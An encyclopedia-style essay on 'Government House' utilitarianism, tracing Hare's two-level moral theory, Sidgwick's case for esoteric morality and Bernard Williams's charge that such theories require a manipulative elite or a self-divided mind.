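# Government House Utilitarianism: Does Two-Level Moral Theory License a Moral Elite?

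## Two levels of moral thinking and the charge against them

Government House utilitarianism is an arrangement in which a utilitarian elite controls a society whose majority may not share its beliefs. The name comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams, who meant it as a criticism. He and the economist Amartya Sen used it in their introduction to *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), a collection of essays for and against utilitarianism. A Government House was the official residence of the governor of a British colony, and the phrase suggests a colony where everyone knows the rules but only the governor and his officials know the reasons for them.

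Williams mainly had two theories in mind. R. M. Hare's two-level utilitarianism was one; Hare held that people should follow simple, deeply held principles in everyday conduct, and that utilitarian reasoning should select those principles. The other was Henry Sidgwick's theory, which was a century older. Sidgwick accepted that the reasoning might have to stay with a few people, though Hare denied that his own theory had any such result.

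### Sidgwick, Hare and Williams

Sidgwick (1838–1900) taught moral philosophy at Cambridge and wrote *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), one of the most careful statements of utilitarianism in English. In 1869 he had resigned his college fellowship because he could no longer honestly profess the Anglican doctrine it required. The historian Stefan Collini (2001) traces the book to the great crisis of Sidgwick's life, which concerned the duties of a role, and to his scrupulous effort to think those duties through. Yet he argued in the book that utilitarians might do best to keep part of their doctrine secret.

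Hare (1919–2002) spent most of his career at Oxford, first at Balliol College and from 1966 as White's Professor of Moral Philosophy. As a prisoner of war of the Japanese, he had worked on the railway from Siam into Burma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, his ambition was to find a way of answering moral questions rationally. He first set out the two levels, under other names, in a 1976 essay, and treated them fully in *Moral Thinking* (1981).

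Williams (1929–2003) was Hare's pupil at Balliol. Another pupil, John Lucas, recalled how the students would plan a day of tutorials to attack one of Hare's settled opinions. Each student brought an answer to what Hare had told the one before, and Williams went last to finish the opinion off, but Hare always withstood the attack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) records that Williams kept a lifelong distaste for his tutor's kind of philosophy and for any attempt to reduce ethics to a system. In 1990 he took the Oxford chair that had been Hare's.

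### Criterion and decision procedure

Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one that results in the most total welfare, counting everyone's welfare equally. Among its defenders, Jeremy Bentham understood welfare as pleasure and freedom from pain, while Hare understood it as the satisfaction of people's desires.

Utilitarianism provides a criterion of rightness, which is an account of what makes an act right. It does not by itself provide a decision procedure, or a method for deciding what to do. A utilitarian therefore need not calculate consequences before every choice, though it is natural to assume otherwise. In *Act-utilitarianism*, R. Eugene Bales (1971) argued that many objections to the theory confuse the criterion with a decision procedure, including the complaints that nobody could apply the theory in practice and that attempts to apply it led to paradox.

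Suppose a father has promised his children a picnic on the river. Under the utilitarian criterion, he ought to keep the promise if, and only if, keeping it leads to better results than breaking it. Usually it does. On the standard account, as Alida Liberman explains it, a promise raises the expectations of the person who receives it, who generally wants what was promised and benefits from getting it. But by the same criterion, the father may do better to keep his promises as a matter of course than to calculate the results each time. Calculation takes time, children's disappointment is hard to measure, and a man who would rather stay in bed is not the best judge of how much a picnic matters.

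Many in the wider group of consequentialists, who judge conduct by its results, accept some version of this. In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Brad Hooker argues that all consequentialists should recommend a decision procedure dominated by rules, but that those who give rules no place in their criterion of right action can run into trouble. Hare was in that position, and his two levels are an attempt to resolve the difficulty.

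### Intuitive and critical thinking

The picnic is Hare's own example. In *Moral Conflicts*, a lecture he gave in Utah, Hare (1978) complicates it with a lifelong friend who turns up from Australia, is in Oxford only for the afternoon, and wants to see the colleges with his wife. The father thinks he ought to keep his promise and also that he ought to look after his friend, but he cannot do both.

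Both of these thoughts belong to what Hare called intuitive thinking. The father has learned from his upbringing that one keeps promises and does not let down old friends, and he applies these principles without working out the consequences of each act. Most moral thinking is of this sort, and Hare thought it good enough for most occasions. But it cannot settle what the father should do that afternoon in Oxford, because the two principles conflict. A further intuition about which matters more would not help him, since it would come from the same upbringing, and the question is whether to trust that upbringing here.

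For this he needs critical thinking, the utilitarian reasoning that settles such conflicts and selects the principles. Hare starts from a claim about moral words. Anyone who judges that a person ought to do something must be ready to make the same judgement about every precisely similar situation, real or imagined. So the father describes his predicament without names, as that of a parent who has promised some children a picnic and has a friend with one free afternoon. That description also fits situations in which he is one of the children or the friend. A verdict he can accept for all of these situations has to do the best, all in all, for everybody concerned. Hare concluded that this is the verdict of an act-utilitarian, someone who applies the utilitarian criterion directly to each act.

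Williams was among those who doubted that so much could follow from the meaning of "ought". But the dispute over Government House utilitarianism does not depend on whether it can, because Sidgwick faces the same charge and reached utilitarianism differently. Williams reports in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that Sidgwick took it to be self-evident that one person's good matters no more than another's.

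The two kinds of thinking need different principles. A critical principle can be as detailed as the case demands, down to the friend's travel plans, as long as it names no particular person. An intuitive principle has to be short and broad. Hare gave several reasons for this, and the plainest is that people have to learn it. If a principle is too complex, nobody can put it into words, and if it is somewhat more complex still, nobody can absorb it even by practice. An intuitive principle also has to carry over between situations that share their main features but differ in the rest. A person without ready responses to those main features would be like someone who has never learned to drive and must decide at every moment what to do with the wheel and the brake.

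In his 1976 essay *Ethical Theory and Utilitarianism*, which Sen and Williams reprinted in their collection, Hare also named three things that ordinary people lack when they try to calculate: time, information, and the self-mastery to resist deceiving themselves in their own interest. He took the last very seriously, and in his lecture he called it "cooking", as in cooking the books. Somebody in a difficult situation can easily persuade himself that a lie would do him a great deal of good and others little harm, when, viewed impartially, its indirect harms are much greater than its benefits.

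A principle that would give better results if people applied it correctly can give worse results once real people adopt it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with adultery. A principle that permits adultery when a marriage is breaking up anyway might do more good than a flat prohibition, if everyone who acted on it judged the state of the marriage honestly. It might do much less good among people who want affairs and are good at finding excuses for them. A principle's observance utility is the good that results when people actually do what it requires, while its acceptance utility is, roughly, the good that results when they set out to do so. Hare selected principles for everyday use by their acceptance utility, which tends to favour simpler rules.

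### Why the principles are more than rules of thumb

Hare objected to calling his intuitive principles "rules of thumb". He pointed out that the term belongs to engineers, gunners and navigators, who use such rules to save time and thought. A navigator who drops one for a better method feels nothing about it, but a decently brought-up person who breaks a promise feels compunction, even when he is sure that he is doing right. Compunction is Hare's word for the unease that comes before or during an act, whereas remorse comes only afterwards.

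In one of his examples, Hare imagines himself crossing back to West Berlin with a young woman, Fräulein Schmidt, hidden in his luggage, because the East German police would otherwise force her to inform on her father. When the guards ask what is in the trunk, he lies. He has no doubt that he ought to lie, but he still feels guilty, and Hare adds that he would be a morally worse man if he felt no guilt.

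The guilt is useful because a person who will set a principle aside whenever that seems best has no protection when self-interest makes it seem best, which is when he needs the principle. Hare therefore wanted parents to "implant" principles in their children, so that the children could not break them without the greatest repugnance and would feel indignation when others did. He did not think this was the whole of moral education, or even the distinctively human part of it, since one can do something similar with a dog.

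The rest is learning to think critically. A person has to do this when principles conflict, as on the afternoon of the picnic, or occasionally when a case is so unusual that the usual principles may not fit it. Hare thought the most important use of critical thinking was deciding which principles to teach the next generation. Whoever selects the principles considers a range of cases and weights each by how likely it is to occur in the lives of the people who will use those principles. The fantastic cases that philosophers invent as objections to utilitarianism therefore count for almost nothing. The principles should also change as circumstances do, though slowly.

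### The archangel and the prole

Hare invented a figure to stand for each kind of thinking. The archangel has unlimited knowledge and no bias. In a new situation, he can survey every possible act and all its consequences at once and see which is best, so he needs only critical thinking. The prole has the ordinary human weaknesses to an extreme degree. He is incapable of critical thinking and has only the intuitive principles he has picked up from others.

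Neither figure exists; real people fall somewhere between the two, and the same person may think more like the archangel on a quiet evening with the facts in front of him than in an argument at work. Hare meant the figures as roles that everyone plays at different times, and his reply to Williams depends on this. But his 1976 essay shows how a reader might take them for two kinds of people. In it, Hare imagines an archangel bringing up ordinary children. The archangel knows that they would make mistakes if they reasoned as he does on every occasion, so he chooses good general principles and implants those. But he will not always be with them, and they will have children of their own to educate, so he also teaches them as much of his own kind of thinking as they can manage.

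### Indirect and esoteric theories

How much the children may know about the source of their principles is a separate question from how they should use them, and Michael Cholbi's *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality* (2020) provides terms for distinguishing the two. Cholbi calls a theory indirect if it accepts or recommends that people sometimes deliberate by principles other than its own fundamental ones, and he gives Hare's theory as an example. Almost any moral theory can take this form. A follower of Kant, for example, might reason from Kant's list of duties rather than directly from the Categorical Imperative, the supreme principle behind them. The reasons for deliberating indirectly can be ordinary, such as saving time. An indirect theory doesn't require anyone to be ignorant of anything, and everyone who lives by it is justified in believing it.

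An esoteric theory goes further. Cholbi calls a theory esoteric if, were it true, it would give sufficient reason for some people not to embrace it, where embracing it means both believing it and relying on it to decide what to do. Such a theory therefore implies that some people ought not to believe the truth about morality. This is not a logical contradiction, because a theory can be true even if its spread does harm. A utilitarian judges everything by its results, and so must judge the spread of utilitarianism the same way.

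Under an indirect theory, people can learn the reasons behind their everyday principles without making those principles work less well, just as a surgeon can read the research behind her checklist and still use it effectively. Under an esoteric theory, there is a reason to keep at least some people from learning the justification for their principles, much as a doctor who prescribes a placebo usually has a reason not to tell the patient.

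Cholbi puts Hare's theory firmly on the indirect side. Williams doubted that it could stay there once actual people had to live by it. He argued that someone has to do the utilitarian reasoning about everyone's principles, and that in a real society this naturally means an elite who understand what the principles are for and a public who simply hold them. If each person does both kinds of thinking instead, he has to hold his principles wholeheartedly while knowing that they are only instruments, which Williams thought he could manage only by a sort of deliberate forgetting. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams called the first arrangement "Government House" utilitarianism, found it in Sidgwick, and connected it with utilitarianism's colonial past. He counted Hare among those who divide the two kinds of thinking within each person's mind.

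## Sidgwick's case for an esoteric morality

Sidgwick came to the subject of secrecy by asking when a utilitarian may make exceptions to rules that everyone accepts, such as those against lying and breaking promises (*The Methods of Ethics*, Book IV, chapter V, section 3).

Sidgwick regarded common-sense morality as a kind of machinery that had developed over centuries and produced happiness fairly well, though not perfectly, and he had no wish to overthrow it. He thought a utilitarian should generally obey it, encourage others to obey it, and handle it with "respectful delicacy". A utilitarian who thinks he has found a better rule has to compare the pleasure and pain of keeping the old rule with those of trying to introduce the new one. Sidgwick admitted that this comparison would be rough.

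Trying to replace an accepted moral rule can itself do harm. Sidgwick thought that a new rule might be too subtle for most people, or might demand more self-control than they have. Someone who breaks the old rule may then weaken it without establishing the new one, since it is easier to destroy a rule than to establish one. His example may also weaken other rules, much as breaking one law encourages lawlessness. He may also harm himself, because habit and other people's sympathy help him resist temptation, and he loses some of that help when he breaks with common opinion.

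### Exceptions open to everyone

Some exceptions only make a rule more precise. Sidgwick's example is a man who lies about how he voted in a secret ballot. A utilitarian objects to lying because lies harm the people they mislead and reduce people's trust in one another's statements. Neither objection applies to the voter. Misleading the questioner does good in this case, and if people stop believing what anyone says about his vote, the ballot becomes more secret. These reasons hold for every voter, so they support a new, more complicated general rule that a utilitarian would be glad to see everyone follow. Sidgwick thought that even a utilitarian who joined a political revolution would usually act on principles that he wanted everyone in similar circumstances to follow.

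In an earlier chapter of *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick had made the same point about legitimate secrets in general. If everyone expects a lie in reply to a question the questioner has no right to ask, the secret is safe. Such exceptions don't need to be concealed and may even work better when everybody knows about them.

### Exceptions that depend on being rare

Sidgwick also thought a utilitarian could consistently believe that his own act would do good and that it would do harm if everyone did the same. An army may break a bridge by marching over it, but a single traveller does not tend to destroy it by crossing. A prudent physician recommends occasional departures from a prescribed diet because they are healthier than perfect regularity. Similarly, a community may need people in general to observe some social rules but benefit from a little irregularity.

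This seems to conflict with Immanuel Kant's principle that an action is right only if the agent could will its maxim, the rule he acts on, to be a universal law. Sidgwick accepted only a weaker version, on which an act that is right for one person must be right, on general grounds, for some class of people. He then allowed the class to consist of people who believe that their act will remain exceptional. As he explained in the earlier chapter, such a person must know that others do not all accept his maxim and have a reasoned conviction that his act will do little to make them accept it. Anybody in that position may do as he does. But if many people began to do it, none of them would still be in that position, so Sidgwick called the application of the principle "self-limiting".

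Sidgwick thought common sense already accepts an exception of this sort for celibacy. If everyone refused to have children, humanity would die out, and from a utilitarian point of view this would be the greatest conceivable crime. Yet common sense does not blame a man for staying single because it makes him happier, since there is no danger of the population shrinking.

A utilitarian might make the same argument about lying. Most people feel strongly that they ought to tell the truth, so general honesty could presumably survive a few liars. On this reasoning, people's firm commitment to a moral rule would be a reason to excuse some individuals from it. Sidgwick did not think anyone could show this reasoning to be necessarily unsound for society as it was, but he thought it would seldom apply, because honesty depends on a different kind of feeling from the wish to marry.

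People still want to marry even though everyone agrees that they may stay single. A moral feeling against lying, however, includes the conviction that lying is wrong for anyone in similar circumstances, whatever that person feels about it. If people came to accept that anyone may lie if he likes, they would have to give up this conviction, and Sidgwick expected the feeling to "decay and vanish" along with it. An exception that relied on other people's honesty would therefore destroy that honesty.

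The exception can therefore last only while most people continue to think it wrong. In a society whose morality does not rest on utilitarian reasoning, one man's lie, or even his stated opinion about lying, might not weaken the general feeling against it. Sidgwick thought that a conscientious person could very rarely be sure enough of this to act on it. Innovation is also more dangerous here than in the ballot case, because the liar does not claim to offer a better rule for others to adopt.

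### Exceptional people and the four conclusions

Sidgwick expected practical doubts to arise mostly over exceptions for people in unusual circumstances, or for people with exceptional "qualities of intellect, temperament, or character". He gave no example in this section, but suppose that most drinkers in a town drink too much, and that the town has come to regard all drinking as wrong. One woman has enough self-control to enjoy a glass of wine without any risk of drinking too much. The rule that best fits the facts is that people with her self-control may drink and others may not. If everyone were an enlightened utilitarian, they would accept this rule. As things are, her neighbours may overrate their own self-control, and the harm her example does by weakening the old rule may outweigh the good the refined rule does.

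She therefore has to consider whom her advice and example will reach, which depends on how public she makes them. Sidgwick drew four conclusions about people in such a position, and the woman can illustrate each of them:

1. It may be right to do something, and to recommend it privately, when it would be wrong to advocate it openly. She might tell an equally steady friend that a little wine is harmless, but not write to the newspaper about it.
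2. It may be right to teach openly to one set of people what it would be wrong to teach to another. She might give a talk on moderate drinking to the steady, but not to reformed drunkards.
3. It may conceivably be right to do in comparative secrecy what it would be wrong to do in front of everyone. She might drink at home with the curtains drawn, but not in the street.
4. If she can reasonably expect perfect secrecy, it may even be right to do what it would be wrong to recommend by private advice or example. She might then drink alone, though she ought not to mention it even to her friend.

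The fourth conclusion does not require an elite, since the woman tells nobody. Only the first two involve a group with its own moral teaching, because in those cases some people share advice that they withhold from others.

Sidgwick called all these conclusions paradoxical, and he granted that the plain man rejects the idea of an esoteric morality. Williams condemned the passage, whereas de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend it in *Secrecy in consequentialism*. Sidgwick's own defence included the point, made in a footnote in the seventh edition of *The Methods of Ethics* (1907), that common sense admits something similar in particular cases. People commonly think it wrong to express disturbing religious or political opinions in a public speech but legitimate to publish them in a book. This example gives some support to the second conclusion, because books and speeches reach different audiences,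 but little to the third and fourth, because publishing an opinion does not keep it secret.

### Why the doctrine of secrecy must itself be secret

Ordinary people also believe that secrecy cannot make a bad act good. Sidgwick thought there were strong utilitarian reasons for maintaining this belief, even though he did not think it strictly true. Social disapproval helps restrain bad conduct, but people cannot disapprove of what they never hear about. People are already inclined to hide their wrongdoing, and a doctrine that secrecy sometimes excuses it would encourage them further. In most cases, concealment also seriously damages a person's own habits of truthfulness.

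By his own criterion, a utilitarian ought not to spread the belief that secrecy can make an act right if it would do harm for people in general to hold it. Sidgwick concluded that those who hold this belief should keep it "comparatively secret", along with the belief that an esoteric morality is expedient. If this proved too difficult, it might be best for common sense to reject both beliefs. A utilitarian might thus reasonably want mankind to reject some of his conclusions. He might even want "the vulgar", or ordinary people, to keep away from utilitarianism as a whole, in so far as its vague and complicated calculations would lead them to bad results.

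The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004) calls Sidgwick's view a very indirect form of utilitarianism. It is also esoteric in Cholbi's terms, because Sidgwick's utilitarian has a reason to hope that some people never learn the theory.

Sidgwick nevertheless published all this in a book that went through five editions in his lifetime. Perhaps he thought that few of the people it could harm would read as far as Book IV, or that the harm would be slight. In his preface he described the book's immediate aim as knowledge, not practice.

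He also expected the "swarm of perplexities and paradoxes" to vanish in a community made up entirely of enlightened utilitarians. Nobody there could justify a lie by assuming that others in his position would tell the truth, because they would reason as he does. Exceptions for people with special qualities would remain, but nobody would need to hide them. The woman could drink her wine in the street, and her neighbours would understand why she may and they may not. Sidgwick thought every enlightened utilitarian must want such a community, because moral disagreement weakens people's resistance to temptation. But he thought some disagreement might be a necessary evil in existing societies, whose members differed so much in intellectual and moral development.

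### Rebels and professions

Sidgwick thought that two contradictory opinions about the same act might both be useful, although they cannot both be correct. It might be best for one man to do something and for his neighbours to blame him for it. A utilitarian who thinks the act right cannot sincerely join in the blame, but he may decide not to challenge it.

Sidgwick found this attitude in common opinions about rebellion. People think that rebellion is sometimes morally necessary, and also that governments should always resist it vigorously and, if it fails, punish at least the ringleaders with extreme penalties, since otherwise people would rebel without sufficient cause. But a government can hardly punish rebels so severely unless the public condemns them as wicked, not just as people who misjudged their chances. Public opinion must therefore condemn even the rebels who were right to rebel.

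For similar reasons, a profession might usefully relax some moral rule while the rest of society still disapproves of breaking it. Sidgwick named no profession here, but he had discussed advocates in his chapter on truthfulness. Jurors know that an advocate is supposed to put his client's case as plausibly as he can, yet a skilful advocate may still persuade them that he sincerely believes the client innocent. Sidgwick left open how far this sort of hypocrisy was justifiable.

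Sidgwick was less tolerant of such arrangements in general. He thought a permanent conflict between moral codes did such grave harm that an enlightened utilitarian would usually try to end it. The utilitarian could argue openly that the profession needed its relaxed rule, or try to get its conscientious members to enforce the ordinary one. Sidgwick expected him to do the second in most cases, because on examination such relaxations usually turn out to serve the convenience of individuals rather than the interest of the community.

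### What depends on the facts about the public

Some of this follows almost directly from the utilitarian criterion. Telling people about an act is a separate act with its own results, so an act can be right even when openly advocating it would be wrong. Two audiences may also respond differently to the same teaching, and witnesses may copy what they see. Sidgwick worded all four conclusions as claims about what may be right, so a utilitarian can accept them by assuming only that publicity sometimes changes the results. The same assumption shows that it could be right to keep the doctrine of secrecy itself secret.

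Showing that utilitarians should actually keep things from the public requires further assumptions. Sidgwick assumed that many people could not be trusted with a more refined rule, that a breach of the old rule usually destroys more than it builds, and that people would treat the doctrine of secrecy as an excuse. He appealed to experience for the second assumption, but only in general terms. His case also requires the utilitarian to know who has the exceptional qualities, whom the truth would harm, and how long a secret will last. A person who wants an exemption is badly placed to judge any of this. If the woman in the town has overrated her self-control, her secret drinking is no better than anyone else's, and secrecy makes it less likely that a neighbour will stop her.

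Sidgwick did not think that ordinary people were ignorant of right and wrong. In *The Sanctions of Utilitarianism*, Harrison (2001) points out that Sidgwick found an "unconscious utilitarianism" in common-sense morality. On Harrison's reading, ordinary people and philosophers alike know what they ought to do. The esoteric part would then consist mainly of the reasons behind the rules and some unusual exceptions to them.

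Sidgwick's limits on secrecy also depend on the facts. He held that cases for secret exceptions are rare, that concealment damages truthfulness, and that lasting conflict between moral codes is a grave evil. Because these are all claims about results, they give a utilitarian strong reasons against secrecy in most cases but do not rule it out in principle. If a group could reliably conceal its conduct without becoming less truthful or unsettling anyone else's morals, the utilitarian criterion would permit it much more secrecy than Sidgwick expected.

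## Williams's charge that the theory needs an elite or a divided mind

Sidgwick had asked when secrecy would do more good than harm, but Williams asked who does the utilitarian thinking. If most people should not think as utilitarians, the reasoning that justifies their everyday morality has to happen somewhere else, and Williams did not believe there was any good place for it. He worked on this argument from 1973 to 1985. It included the comparison with colonial rule from the start, although the name "Government House utilitarianism" came later.

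### How the charge developed

The charge goes back to *Utilitarianism* (1973), in which J. J. C. Smart defended act-utilitarianism and Williams attacked it. Smart held that blaming somebody is an act like any other, so a utilitarian should blame people when blaming them does good, whether or not they acted wrongly. In a society with magical beliefs, for example, a utilitarian might do best to praise and blame people by the local standards, because utilitarian comments would only confuse them.

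Williams objected that blame would lose much of its effect if everybody understood it as Smart did. Blame changes what people do largely because the person blamed asks himself whether he deserves it. If he learns that the others considered only whether blaming him would be useful, he has less reason to take it to heart. People who blame on Smart's principles therefore have to hide what they are doing. Williams added that someone who accepts these principles can hardly blame himself, since he knows why he is doing it, and the lack of openness then "stands between the man and himself". This objection already contains the outline of the later charge, because the hidden purpose divides one group from another or a person from himself.

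Later in the book, when discussing government, Williams complained that utilitarian writers often leave unclear what position in society the person making the utilitarian judgements holds. Smart's utilitarians could observe and influence the magical society but did not belong to it. They reminded Williams of colonial administrators who practised indirect rule, governing through local institutions and customs.

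He then supposed that utilitarians run the government and that much of the public does not think as they do. The public might make demands for non-utilitarian reasons. If the government ignores them, it must stay in power by some means other than responding to the public. Alternatively, the public might make no such demands because its non-utilitarian wishes concern only private matters. Williams thought this could happen only if the government had encouraged it or brought it about. He called the situation "inherently manipulative" and thought it would very probably require coercion or severe political restrictions.

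This argument is somewhat hasty, because a utilitarian government has its own reason to give people what they want. If the public demands a severe sentence for a murderer because he deserves it, the government may agree because refusing would cause distress. But it would then be responding to the strength of the public's wish and ignoring the reason for it, so Williams's complaint would still have some force.

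The name appeared in 1982, when Sen and Williams wrote in their introduction to *Utilitarianism and beyond* of what "might be called" Government House utilitarianism, an outlook that favours rule by a utilitarian elite. A footnote cites Williams's 1973 remarks on the utilitarian elite. The wording suggests that the phrase was new, but Williams's essay on Sidgwick, *The point of view of the universe* (reprinted 2009), also dates from 1982, and it is uncertain which of the two used it first. In 1985, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams applied the name to Sidgwick's outlook and gave the argument its fullest form.

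### The argument in steps

Suppose Anna's oldest friend, drunk and stranded, rings her at two in the morning, and she drives across the city to fetch him without working out whether this will increase total welfare. Sidgwick and Hare could both approve, because people probably fare better with friends like Anna than with friends who calculate.

Williams agreed with them up to this point. In his half of Smart and Williams's book, he argued that utilitarian thinking could be disastrous if it became widespread, using conflict as an example. A strict utilitarian facing a ruthless opponent must always take the least bad step that will prevent the worst outcome. The opponent knows this and raises the stakes, so the utilitarian has to respond again. Each of the utilitarian's steps makes sense by itself, but together they may lead to catastrophe. People brought up to stop short, even at some loss,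 have a better chance of containing the conflict.

Williams's quarrel was with the place that this leaves for the theory. His argument of 1985 can be set out as follows:

1. People do more good overall if they have dispositions such as loyalty and truthfulness than if they calculate the results of each act.
2. For a utilitarian, these dispositions are valuable only as instruments. They lead people to act in certain ways, and those acts increase welfare.
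3. The dispositions work only if the people who have them do not regard them as instruments.
4. So people cannot look at their dispositions as a utilitarian does while they are living by them.
5. But somebody has to look at them in that way if utilitarian reasoning is to select or justify them.
6. So the utilitarian reasoning has to take place at some distance from the dispositions, either in other people or in the same people at other times. Otherwise it takes place nowhere in actual life.

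The third premise is the most open to dispute. Williams defended it by pointing out that a disposition such as loyalty includes feelings and judgements as well as a tendency to act. Part of Anna's loyalty is her conviction that letting her friend down would be bad in itself. If she came to think that loyalty had no value apart from its results, she would lose part of what made her loyal.

Learning that loyalty is useful should do Anna no harm, since she can believe that loyal people are happier and still value loyalty for its own sake. The difficulty comes from the word "only" in the second premise. A utilitarian who understands the theory thinks that loyalty has no value beyond its usefulness, which conflicts with Anna's conviction.

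Williams was more cautious about this in 1982, when he and Sen treated it as partly an empirical question how much people's dispositions would be disturbed if they knew those dispositions were basically instruments. In 1985 he wrote as if he knew the answer, though he had produced no new evidence about how people think.

Sen and Williams also argued for the fifth premise in their 1982 introduction. Choosing the best principles for a society requires a great deal of information about what its members want, or would want if they were better informed. They complained that utilitarians tend to treat this information as though it existed outside the society. Somebody has to collect it, which takes research and institutions, and the institutions will change what people want. In their view, a society is utilitarian only if people run it on utilitarian lines, not merely if it does well by utilitarian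 standards.

### A class of people

A particular group, such as some officials or philosophers, could hold the theory. They would understand why loyalty is worth encouraging and would have schools encourage it. Anna would simply be loyal. Nobody's mind would be divided, because neither she nor the officials would have to look at her loyalty in two ways. Williams read Sidgwick this way.

Williams granted that this version had "one kind of realism", because it gave the theory an actual social location. The theory has to belong to a particular group of people before one can ask how they come by their knowledge, how they keep their position and what they tell everyone else.

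Williams thought the realism ended there, because utilitarians had a deluded idea of what such an elite would be like. He did not explain the remark, but he had written in his book with Smart that we have to reckon with the "unideal agent", not the ideal observer, an imaginary judge who is fully informed and perfectly impartial. Real officials have careers to think of and an interest in being needed. Hare's worry about "cooking" applies to them as much as to a father who would rather stay in bed than take his children on a picnic, and the public cannot correct reasoning it does not know about.

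Williams also objected to the way such an elite would have to regard other people. He accepted that an unequal society can leave room for respect and decent relations as long as nobody in it realises that things could be different. A landlord and his tenants might treat each other decently, for example, if they all took their positions for granted. A utilitarian elite could not be innocent in this way. Utilitarians believe in deliberately changing society and people's attitudes for the better, so the elite's members would know that they could try to change the division between themselves and the public.

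Sidgwick had a partial answer to this. He thought every enlightened utilitarian must want a community in which everyone is enlightened, so his elite would have reason to work towards its own disappearance. But if Williams's third premise is true, the members of that community would still need dispositions they did not regard as instruments, even though they all understood the theory. The division between the elite and everyone else would become a division within each person's mind.

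### A cool hour

The same person might do both kinds of thinking at different times. On Sunday afternoon, Anna asks whether loyalty is worth having and concludes on utilitarian grounds that it is. When the telephone rings that night, she gets into the car without going through the reasons again. Williams called such a period of reflection the "cool hour", a phrase he took from the eighteenth-century moralist Bishop Joseph Butler.

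On this version, nobody else has to manage Anna's morality or keep anything from her. Sen and Williams found this version in Hare's 1976 essay, where he reserved critical thinking for a cool hour with time to investigate the facts. But they also found signs of a division between people, because Hare contrasted philosophically minded people with "the ordinary man", whose principles are not designed for unusual cases. They pointed out that the two ways of dividing the levels are compatible. In 1985 Williams presented Hare's theory only as an example of the psychological version.

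Anna's loyalty and her critical thinking can each interfere with the other. She is still a friend when she reflects on Sunday afternoon, so she may not be able to judge her own loyalty impartially. Hare's critical thinking requires her to treat her ideals as one set of preferences among everyone's, counted according to their strength, and people do not usually see their ideals that way. Then on Sunday night she has to act wholeheartedly on a disposition that she described that afternoon as a useful device.

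Williams thought it artificial to suppose that a deep commitment to friendship could alternate with utilitarian reflections on a timetable. He argued that because these reflections are alien to the commitment, the person would need some kind of "willed forgetting" to keep them from weakening her resolve under pressure. The forgetting would keep the reflections apart from the commitment within one mind, much as class barriers kept utilitarian thinking apart from ordinary morality in the society Sidgwick imagined.

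Much of this argument depends on the word "alien". People often think critically about their attachments and then return to them. Anna might wonder on Sunday whether she has been too indulgent with her friend, decide that she has not, and be more ready to help him that night. Williams accepted this kind of reflection, in which she considers her loyalty in light of other things she cares about, but he objected to reflection that gives none of these things any value of its own. Such reflection is plausibly more unsettling, but he did not show that it would unsettle everyone, or that only forgetting could prevent this. He and Hare argued about this directly in 1988.

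### Nowhere in actual life

In his half of Smart and Williams's book, Williams argued that indirect utilitarians are under constant pressure towards the view that nobody needs to hold the theory at all. Once they admit that it may be better for people not to think as utilitarians, they have no obvious place to stop, and they may end up asking only that people think in whatever way is best. Custom and luck might already have given people the best possible dispositions, so that total welfare is as high as it can be without a single utilitarian alive. Williams held that a theory with no influence on how anybody thinks was no longer worth calling utilitarianism. He left open whether this made utilitarianism unacceptable or meant only that no one ought to accept it.

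Someone who distinguishes a criterion from a decision procedure, as Bales did, can accept the second of these fairly easily. A criterion of rightness could be true even if nobody used it or had ever heard of it. But this would not help Hare, whose theory needs people who do the critical thinking.

By 1985 Williams had come to think that a utilitarian could end up in this position without noticing. He argued that reflecting in the cool hour is one of the things a person does in his life, and that he has the same character then as at other times. The person may instead imagine that he leaves himself behind, surveys everything, including his own character, from what Sidgwick called "the point of view of the universe", and then returns to ordinary life. If so, he is less likely to notice the conflict between his view of his dispositions and the view of the world that they give him.

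### Four separate complaints

Williams made at least four complaints in this argument, and they do not all count equally against Sidgwick and Hare. One way to separate them is to imagine an elite whose members want only the general good and tell everyone what they are doing and why.

One complaint is that a few people decide what morality everyone else will live by. The elite's benevolence does not answer this complaint, and its honesty does so only if the public can use what it learns to challenge the elite. The complaint applies to Sidgwick, though less neatly than the name "Government House" suggests, since a woman who drinks wine in secret does not govern anyone. It applies to Hare only if, in practice, different people would do the thinking at each of his two levels.

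Williams also complained of concealment. In a 1985 discussion of the American philosopher John Rawls, he described an ideal of transparency, under which a society's ethical institutions should not depend on its members misunderstanding how they work. He did not think this required people to be able to state all their principles. It is merely decent, he wrote, to hope that personal relations do not rest on deceit, but idiotic to think that one can make their basis totally explicit. So Anna's morality would not fail to meet this ideal just because she could not explain it.

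An honest elite would meet this complaint, but a merely benevolent one might not. In Smart and Williams's book, Williams imagined an enlightened community whose citizens are losing their commitment to utilitarianism. The government sets up a reservation where people with strongly non-utilitarian beliefs can live as they please, then secretly televises the worst results to everyone else as a warning. Many of the acts on the reservation would be right by the utilitarian criterion, because they help to keep the other citizens utilitarian, but the residents would not know this. The government wishes nobody any harm, yet it uses the residents for a purpose that it hides from them.

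Whether an elite could remain honest depends on the third premise. Suppose the elite explains to the public why it encourages loyalty. If people remain as loyal as before, the elite never needed secrecy, and the arrangement is a division of labour, which might be acceptable if the public could hold the elite to account. If people become less loyal, a utilitarian elite has a reason to stop explaining. Sidgwick openly accepted that a utilitarian may have such reasons. Hare's theory does not require one group to deceive another, so the complaint applies to it only if Williams was right that each person would have to keep something from himself.

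The complaint about character does not depend on an elite. For both Sidgwick and Hare, the value of Anna's loyalty lies in its results, and this would still be true in a community of equals who discussed utilitarianism openly. Honesty and goodwill would not remove the difficulty, because it lies in what a utilitarian believes about loyalty. The complaint therefore applies to Sidgwick's ideal community as much as to a colony.

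The last and broadest of the four complaints is about judging from outside human life altogether. Williams thought that science could properly aim to describe the world independently of any particular perspective, but that the task of ethical thought was to help people construct a world in which they can have a social and personal life. A wholly external standpoint would provide roughly the concepts of physics, which do not include loyalty. Williams's complaint still leaves room for people to examine their morality critically. Nicholas Smyth distinguishes the "outside" perspective that Williams himself used to reflect on beliefs and practices from Sidgwick's point of view of the universe, which Williams regarded as a philosopher's fiction.

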